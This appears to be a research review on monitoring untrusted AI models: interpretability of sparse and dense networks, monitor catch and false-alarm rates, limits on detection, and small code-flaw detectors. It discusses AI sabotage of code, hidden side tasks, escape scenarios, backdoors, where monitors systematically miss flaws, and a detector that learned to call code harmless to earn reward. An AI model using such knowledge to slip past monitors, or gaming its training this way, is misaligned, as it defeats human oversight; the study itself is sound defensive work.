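Explaining more behaviours does not solve the problem, because the search for circuits discards whatever a task does not need. Suppose a monitor contains a mechanism that lowers the score of any file from one particular supplier. An inspector writes 500 tasks, none of which includes a file from that supplier, so switching the mechanism off makes no difference to any of them. The search looks for the smallest circuit that works for each task, so it leaves the mechanism out of all 500 explanations, even though each explanation is correct.

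A more careful inspector would follow the leftover edges, such as the 32 of 41 that the quotation circuit does not use. Those edges show that the same components take part in other computations. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes in this circuit keep the same meaning across all the training text.

Explanations of the chosen behaviours can also be wrong. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods" and "is" after the same phrase with a man's name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search found about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time.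 The sensible version of the task, in which the next word is "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The search had apparently created the nonsense circuit by choosing which parts of the model to switch off.

In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. The model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of these found only the rule about the second name, which gives the wrong answer when both people have the same gender.

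Drori blames these results on the search method, not on weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set the discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fix them at their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an opponent switches back on whichever combination of discarded parts does the most damage. A circuit that passed would be much less likely to depend on a lucky choice of what to remove.

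### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study single weights across the whole range of training text, so they don't need to choose tasks. Even a small weight-sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so they use software to do all the reading.

They first set one weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at every token. They then give a language model, usually Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the passages where the prediction changed most. It proposes 100 short Python rules for that weight, each of which is true or false at each token, and the software keeps the best one. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from", the words that load other code in Python.

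To score a rule, they compare the model's loss in four conditions. $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule is true, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ is the loss when it is present only where the rule is false. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0} \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rest}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

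A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so the score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that was always true would score 1 but explain nothing, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that is true at more than half of the tokens. With this limit, a rule that picked tokens at random could score about 0.5 at most.

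A rule might still fit only the text that produced it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore test it on new text, and then on ten further samples. A weight counts as robustly explained if its average score on the ten samples reaches 0.75 and is reliably higher than an unexplained weight would get. They tested Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that pass:

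| Model | Same text | New text | Robust over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models clearly do better, and the gap widens as the test gets stricter. The exact percentages are less certain, because some language models write better rules than others. Changing the language model moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 are robustly explained.

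Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no robust explanation for 85% of the nonzero weights in the version of Gao and colleagues' model that they tested. They conclude that people can explain the great majority of the parameters in these models, but that majority includes the weights that are zero, which make up about 99% of the total and need no explanation because they have no effect.

The true share of explainable weights could be higher, because the rules can express only simple patterns of nearby tokens. For example, one weight stops the model from closing a quotation too early. When the rule could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The rules can't easily express that a variable received a password forty lines earlier,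 so a code monitor might have many weights that follow a clear pattern but still fail the test. The test also sampled only neuron weights, not attention weights.

However, even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron in Drori's sparse model that is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "said". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and they examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Some raise the neuron's activity on verbs of speech, some lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. "Detects verbs of speech" is a fair label, but it leaves out most of what feeds into the neuron.

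The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure on this text. They may do nothing useful, or they may matter on text that the sample did not contain. In general, this method misses any weight that matters only on inputs absent from the test text, because removing that weight leaves the loss unchanged.

### Ordinary neurons may be readable after all

Several studies from 2026 challenge the assumption that ordinary models are unreadable, on which the case for training special ones rests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model with more than 450,000 neurons. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost exactly how it chooses between singular and plural verbs. Many earlier researchers had examined the output of each layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons.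 Circuits made from those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons.

Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But 257 neurons is a lot for one short question, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily. The commenter who proposed the stricter test for Drori's circuits also suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same weakness, but had not checked.

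Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata reports that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated functions developed them in a way that makes sense. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

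Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activity counts. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic may respond weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons more directly. AI agents described neurons in a different Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That test is fairly easy because the comparison is with random text. In a harder one, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

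Many neurons look confusing because researchers label them by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel author John. The two topics can seem unrelated if the neuron is labelled only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

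The 0.4% that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for a dense model doesn't necessarily contradict these findings, because it is a figure for single weights and their dense models were tiny compared with Qwen3-32B. A dense neuron adds up thousands of small contributions, and the total can follow a recognisable concept even if no single contribution does. An inspector might therefore know what a dense neuron responds to without being able to trace why.

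Another obstacle is the amount there is to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token to stop its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the smallest model needed 38% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but because the largest has far more neurons, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This favours keeping a monitor small, though 14,000 neurons per token is still far more than a person can follow. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

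### Does a monitor still need special training?

If these findings hold up, there are far fewer situations that call for specially trained models. Operators who only want to understand some of a monitor's behaviours could use an ordinary model and read its neurons. They would avoid the hundredfold or greater increase in compute that weight sparsity requires, and they could choose a model that is far better at understanding code.

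Reading ordinary neurons may also help auditors find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted during the further training. A company that turns an open model into a code monitor could use the same comparison to see what its own training changed, but this would not rule out hidden behaviours already present in the original model.

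testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related objection to Goodfire's work. The original purpose of reverse-engineering models was partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, but how readable a neuron appears depends on the text that researchers give it. A label based on ordinary code is weak evidence of what the neuron would do on a very unusual file.

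Weight sparsity could still be worth its drawbacks because it can leave a neuron with few enough input weights to list. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. An inspector can examine all nine and start working out what could ever activate the neuron, including inputs that nobody has tried. A dense neuron has thousands of input weights, and almost any of them might matter in some unusual combination. Nobody has yet done this analysis for a whole weight-sparse model, and most of the nonzero weights are still unexplained, so operators cannot use it to certify a monitor today.

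## How good does a monitor have to be?

A monitor that catches 60% of sabotage can be good enough if its operators only need to catch the untrusted model once, but it is far too weak if they need to catch it every time. False alarms matter too, because sabotage is probably rare and people have to look into every alarm.

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful outputs that a monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A monitor usually gives each output a score and flags those above a *threshold* chosen by its operators. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also raises more false alarms. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in human auditors. A researcher carried out ten experiments honestly and produced twelve versions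 with deliberate flaws. Auditors read the records of one version at a time and estimated the probability that it contained sabotage. With a threshold of 54%, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged work and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. Lowering the threshold to 30% would have raised these rates to 82% and 73%.

*Balanced accuracy* at a given threshold is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless outputs that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1% has a balanced accuracy of (60 + 99)/2, or 79.5%. Flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random all give 50%.

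*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.59, which was not significantly better than guessing. But two monitors with the same AUROC can differ at the thresholds that are practical to use. In *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), two small monitors both had an AUROC of 0.81, but at a false alarm rate of 5% one caught 51% of the attacks and the other 43%.

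### When sabotage is rare

Suppose an untrusted model writes 100,000 code changes and sabotages 10 of them. A monitor with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 6 of the 10, along with about 1,000 harmless changes. Engineers then have about 1,006 changes to read, which an audit budget of 1% would just about cover. If they could read only 100, they would have to raise the flagging threshold until the false alarm rate was about 0.1%, and they would probably catch fewer than 6 of the sabotaged changes.

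Neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC reflects this problem, because both ignore the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example of a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its alarms are real, but if 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% of the same detector's alarms are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to 47.4%. In general, if attacks become ten times rarer, the false alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the share of real alarms the same.

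Operators can also raise the base rate by checking only the outputs that could do serious harm. Suppose all 10 sabotaged changes are in login and payment code, which accounts for 5,000 of the 100,000 changes. If the monitor checks only those 5,000, it still catches 6 of the sabotaged changes and raises only 50 false alarms, but it can't catch sabotage anywhere else.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether operators count steps or whole sessions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a harmless session as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. If an AI agent takes 50 steps per session and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless sessions will have at least one.

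A large developer needs a false alarm rate far below 1%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of coding work by its internal agents over five months. About 1,000 records triggered moderate alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 records, whereas a 1% false alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts. The monitor's catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how much misbehaviour it missed.

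### One catch or one miss

An untrusted model may attempt sabotage more than once. If a monitor has catch rate $c$ and the model makes $n$ independent attempts, then

$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1-(1-c)^n \qquad P(\text{all caught}) = c^n$$

If a monitor catches 60% of attempts, the chance that it catches at least one of five is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%. The chance that it catches all five is $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

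The 99% chance of at least one catch matters if one catch ends the deployment. For example, a company might stop using a model as soon as its engineers confirm that the model planted a flaw on purpose. A mediocre monitor can then be very useful, if the damage from any earlier attempts is tolerable. The first attempt still has a 40% chance of getting through. The engineers also have to recognise the sabotage when they read a flagged change. If they recognise it only half the time, the effective catch rate is 30%, and the chance of at least one confirmed catch in five attempts falls to 83%.

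The 8% matters if a single miss is a disaster, such as a flaw that lets the model copy itself to computers its developers do not control. To have a 95% chance of catching all five attempts, the monitor would need a catch rate of about 99%. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express this kind of repeated risk as a half-life. Applied to monitoring, it is the number of attempts after which the chance of having avoided disaster has fallen to one half:

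$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log c}$$

A monitor's half-life is the number of attempts after which the chance that it has caught every one falls to 50%. It is 1.4 attempts for a 60% catch rate and 69 attempts for a 99% catch rate. Any monitor will eventually miss an attempt if the model keeps trying, so operators also have to limit how many dangerous opportunities the model gets.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic if the operator is counting on at least one catch. A monitor that misses one kind of flaw may well miss it every time. Shenoy and colleagues found this pattern when several people audited the same work. A single audit fully identified a given flaw 17% of the time, and each flaw had between four and five audits on average. If the misses had been independent, the auditors together should have fully identified nearly 60% of the flaws.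 They fully identified 42%, and nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33. An untrusted model that repeated one of those 16 flaws five times might never be caught.

### The best that any monitor could do

Some sabotage may look exactly like ordinary work, and then no monitor, however capable, can detect it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses a classical statistical result to show how well the best possible monitor could do.

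Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of harmless outputs and $P_1$ that of harmful ones. The *total variation distance* between them, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output. For example, suppose 30% of harmless code changes and 80% of harmful ones look odd, and the rest look ordinary. If the monitor can only distinguish odd changes from ordinary ones, the largest difference is 50 percentage points, so TV is 0.5.

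Now take any monitor, and let $A$ be the set of outputs that it lets through. It lets through a share $P_0(A)$ of harmless outputs and catches a share $1-P_1(A)$ of harmful ones, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_0(A)-P_1(A)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$$

The last step holds because TV is defined as the largest such difference over all sets. A monitor reaches the limit if it lets through exactly the outputs that are more likely to come from harmless work than from harmful work. In the example, that means flagging every odd change, which gives a catch rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 30% and a balanced accuracy of 75%. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a random monitor averages the results of several fixed ones.

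The same inequality means the catch rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV. A monitor that catches 60% of sabotage with a 1% false alarm rate is possible only if TV is at least 0.59. Nobody knows the TV for real code changes, so operators can't use the bound to certify a monitor. But the bound explains why a more capable monitor might not help, and it shows that giving the monitor more information, such as the results of running the code, can raise the limit.

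Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts. Let $\mathrm{TV}_H$ be the largest difference for any set of outputs that a certain class of monitors can pick out, given what those monitors know. Then

$$1-\mathrm{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_H)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_H-\mathrm{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

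The irreducible part of a monitor's shortfall is what no monitor could detect from the output. The knowledge part is what a better-informed monitor could detect but no monitor in this class can. The utilisation part is what this monitor missed despite having the knowledge to detect it. Suppose TV is 0.8, $\mathrm{TV}_H$ is 0.5 and a monitor has a balanced accuracy of 65%. Of its 35-point shortfall from 100%, 10 points are irreducible, 15 come from missing knowledge and 10 from poor use of the knowledge it has.

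### Nine language models and a 20-line program

Xu built a test in which TV is known exactly. An AI service holds personal data about several customers. One of them asks for a detail such as a delivery address, the service answers with a value, and the monitor must either approve the answer or block it as a leak of another customer's data. There are 40 kinds of detail, each with a list of four equally plausible values.

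In the hardest version, a leaked value comes from the same list as a correct one, so a leaked address looks just like the customer's own. TV is 0, so no monitor can beat guessing, and all nine language models that Xu tested did about as well as guessing. In the easiest version, the leaked value is always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in "your delivery address is O+". TV is 1, and a 20-line program that checks whether the value is on the right list scores 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, and the best reached only 70%.

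Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested detail, and tested seven of the models with it. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. In the hardest version, the same instruction made no real difference, as the bound requires. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from poor utilisation. The models could already recognise addresses, but they did not reliably use that ability without the instruction.

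In another version, a leak always shows one particular value from the right list, and a correct answer never does. TV is again 1, but general knowledge about addresses doesn't reveal which of four plausible addresses indicates a leak. The models scored 49.8%, and only a monitor that had this specific fact could do better.

The results are encouraging for small specialised monitors, because a program short enough to read in a few minutes can beat language models with billions of weights when people can state exactly what to look for. A developer could write a separate check for each known danger, such as passwords in outgoing messages, and people could inspect every check in full. Ben-Levi and colleagues also found that automatically generated hints about what to check usually help weak language models, but the best of these models still caught only about half of the attacks at a 5% false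 alarm rate.

The advantage disappears when nobody can write the rule. The rule that a delivery address should look like an address fits in one sentence, but no such rule defines sabotage-free code, so operators would still need a language model to look for unlisted tricks.

Xu's results also do not rule out that capability matters. Xu found no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, but a sample of nine models could reveal only a very strong link. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several approved or blocked nearly everything. A score with an adjustable threshold might have revealed more ability than these yes-or-no verdicts did. Even after the extra instruction, the models fell 16 points short of perfect, and Xu leaves open whether greater capability would close that gap.

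*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found a clearer difference between weak and strong monitors. The monitors read an AI agent's written reasoning and predicted whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its working material. The two weak monitors fell significantly short of the best achievable prediction in all 15 comparisons, while the strong ones did so in 3 of 18. In many of their misses, the weak monitors had misread reasoning that already settled what the agent would do. One weak monitor improved a lot when it first had to predict the agent's next action, which supports Xu's point about instructions, but it still fell short.

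### How much the capability gap matters

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or expose an opponent, and they rated each model separately in the two roles. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a guard with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

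$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points lower therefore wins 1 game in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They fitted lines to the results and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points above the guard's.

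| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who picked sides at random in Debate would succeed half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. Oversight can also happen in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The estimates assume the most favourable number of stages.

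The figure for Backdoor Code is the most relevant to a code monitor, but it is uncertain. In the games, even the strongest opponents did not win much more than half the time against the weakest guards, so the 10% depends on the fitted lines holding for other models. Stronger models won more often as opponents, but mainly because their hidden flaws were more likely to work. When a flaw worked, a stronger model was no better at getting it past the guard. The programs were also short, and people would often have found the flaws obvious.

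Later measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, point in the same direction. METR gave agents a main task and a secret side task, had other models monitor the records of their work, and set the alarm threshold to allow 5% false alarms. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. When monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, they missed more side tasks the further the agent's time horizon exceeded their own. Against GPT-5, the average catch rate was 52% without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. These figures are noisy because METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and set each threshold from about six innocent runs.

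METR's examples suggest that capability affects how a monitor interprets evidence as well as whether it detects it. The weakest monitors missed an agent's download of a tool for finding security holes. GPT-4o detected the download but classed it as something that could be part of the assigned task. A monitor that makes this mistake has the necessary evidence but still gives the action a low suspicion score, which Xu would count as poor utilisation.

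*Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control* tested 36 pairings of attacking models and monitors. Monitors generally caught fewer attacks as attackers improved and more as monitors improved, but the error bars were too wide to show whether attackers or monitors improve faster as models advance. In the small study *Can weak AI watch strong AI*, detection rose with monitor size, from 12% for a monitor with 8 billion weights to 50% for one with 70 billion, but no monitor caught the hidden backdoors.

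*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models have more trouble spotting even honest mistakes when a stronger model makes them. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to notice, while a strong model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. But checking work can be easier than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged steps in their own mathematical proofs correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This gives some hope that a monitor can be weaker than the model it watches, but the test did not include a capability gap, because each model checked its own work.

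Better procedures can partly make up for a monitor being weaker than the model it watches. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, 2026) reports that a better monitoring set-up allowed weaker models to oversee stronger agents. But a monitor also needs to understand the model it watches. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that a monitor's accuracy is close to the best possible if it predicts the watched model's behaviour well. By this measure, the ideal monitor is a copy of the watched model, but a copy is no use to operators who do not trust that model. A small transparent monitor would be easier to trust, but it would probably be much worse at predicting a frontier model's behaviour.

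## How well do small models find sabotage and flaws in code?

A small model trained to find security flaws can match far larger models at finding known types of flaw, but it may also flag nearly all code that has no known flaw. There is much less evidence about deliberate sabotage. None of these studies tests a model that is transparent by construction.

Most of the research concerns *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Software projects publish many fixes for them, so researchers can use the code before a fix as a flawed example and the code after it as a harmless one. There is no comparable record of sabotage by AI models, so studies of vulnerabilities are the main indirect evidence of how well a small monitor would detect it.

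### Why sabotage is harder to judge than a bug

A missing security check looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose. A monitor can flag the code in both cases, but honest mistakes are probably far more common and take up the engineers' time. Suppose that at the company whose engineers can read ten of 1,000 code changes a day, 50 changes contain honest flaws and one contains sabotage. Even a perfect flaw detector would flag 51 changes, and unless it can also rank them, the engineers have about a 20% chance of reading the sabotaged one. Even if they do read it, they may fix it as an ordinary mistake and keep using the model that wrote it.

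Some sabotage may not match any known type of flaw. Code that deletes customer records after 30 days is correct if the task asked for 30 days and harmful if the company has to keep them for 90, and the code doesn't show which is true. This problem already affects the review of ordinary bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that many of the issues a code reviewer could raise are false alarms or come from misreading what the user wanted. In everyday use, the reviewer often has an incomplete description of what the code should do.

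A monitor may also need to see a lot of other code to judge a function. A function that passes text to a database is dangerous if the text comes directly from an untrusted user, but safe if another part of the program has already cleaned it. Partly for this reason, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the source code of whole applications instead of single functions.

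Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that CodeQL, a widely used tool that searches code for risky patterns without running it, raised 6,345 warnings about one type of flaw in the multimedia program gpac. Of these, 4,827 came from gpac's convention of not checking for an empty result from certain functions, which never return one when used as intended. When Li and colleagues told OpenAI's coding agent Codex which functions in a project reserve and release memory, the share of known memory leaks it found rose from 68% to 90%.

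### Small models on single functions

The simplest test gives a model a short piece of code, often one function, and asks whether it is vulnerable. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 1 to 8 billion weights for this task by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the short flawed programs and explanations they learned from. On code from real projects, most of the small models answered correctly about 50% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. The best, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, reached 73.3%.

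These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 71% of the samples in the collection of real code are harmless. A program that called everything harmless would be right that often on a test with the same mix. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time on artificial programs but only 53% of the time on real code, so a developer who tested a monitor only on artificial flaws could badly overestimate it. Still, four of the five small models ended up more accurate than GPT-4o, which had taught them.

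Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, used distillation more selectively. They had two larger models reason in writing about whether each piece of code was flawed, then trained a model with 7 billion weights only on the reasoning that reached the right answer. They report that it outperformed the commercial models they compared it with, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also found types of flaw that were not in its training data, and flaws in Java, a language it had not trained on.

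Nie and colleagues then tried to improve the model by rewarding correct answers, but it began to miss far more flaws. To earn the full reward for a flawed function, it had to name the exact type of flaw. They suspect it learned to call code harmless because that was easier. Developers who train a monitor with rewards could run into the same problem.

#### A specialised detector against frontier models

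*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised detector with six general models on 150 functions from Nie and colleagues' test data, 78 of them flawed and 72 harmless.

| Model | Flawed functions caught | Harmless functions flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
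| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

Dahiya and colleagues summarise each result with an *F1 score*, which combines the catch rate, also called *recall*, with *precision*, the share of flagged items that really are flawed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

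F1 is high only if both are high. The specialised detector scored 0.873 and the best general model, Codex 5.3, scored 0.833.

The company SuperIntel both built and tested the detector. It has 80 billion weights, so it is not small. It raised four fewer false alarms than Codex 5.3 and caught two more flaws, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead over the other five models is larger, but four of them caught more flaws. SuperIntel trained the detector to call code harmless when in doubt, so part of the difference comes from its threshold for flagging code. The scoring required models to name the exact type of flaw. A model that flagged a flawed function for a slightly wrong reason got no credit, although in practice that flag would still have alerted the engineers.

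Even a false alarm rate of 9.7% is too high for most monitoring. With 1,000 harmless code changes a day, it would produce 97 false alarms for engineers who can review only ten alerts a day.

#### Why larger models gain so little

Several studies find that model size makes little difference on short pieces of code. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) let models look up descriptions of past flaws, and reports that those with 4 to 8 billion weights did about as well as those with 30 to 32 billion. *SAGE* (2026) reports that performance levelled off between 7 and 34 billion weights. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a detector based on a model with 1.3 billion weights came within 3.4 percentage points of the best one, which used a model with 7 billion. But both detectors used explanations of the code written by GPT-5.4, so the small model did not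 achieve this result on its own.

These results favor small monitors only if the larger models did well. When judging a function requires information from elsewhere in the program, small and large models that see only the function will get similar scores, because their input lacks that information. This missing information accounts for the irreducible part of the shortfall in Xu's analysis, and the remedy is to show the monitor more of the program.

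### Searching whole projects

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, tested 27 models on 500 known vulnerabilities in real software projects. They told each model what type of flaw to look for and let it use up to 15 commands to search and read the project's files. The model then named the files that it judged to contain the flaw. Its F1 score for a project is 1 if it names exactly the files that the developers changed to fix the flaw, and 0 if it names none of them. In a second round, the model received the repaired version of the project, where the right answer was to name no files. These are some of the results:

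| Model | Weights | Average F1 for finding files | Repaired projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | undisclosed | 0.229 | 72% |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 | 97% |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 | 42% |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.101 | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.043 | 19% |
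| Granite-4.0-1B | 1 billion | 0.000 | 0% |

The Antares models are trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. One with 3 billion weights nearly matched GPT-5.5, while general models with fewer than 10 billion weights found almost nothing, so specialised training mattered much more than size. Searching all 500 flawed projects cost $0.60 with the smaller Antares-350M and $141 with GPT-5.5.

In the second round, the Antares models named files in 97% to 99% of the repaired projects, so an alarm from one of them is very weak evidence that a flaw is present. Such a specialist could not be a monitor on its own. Some of the repaired projects may contain other, unrecorded flaws of the same type, but this is unlikely to explain such a high rate. Granite-4.0-1B raised no false alarms on repaired projects, but only because it never named any files. An Antares model might still help engineers who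 already distrust a code change by suggesting where to look first.

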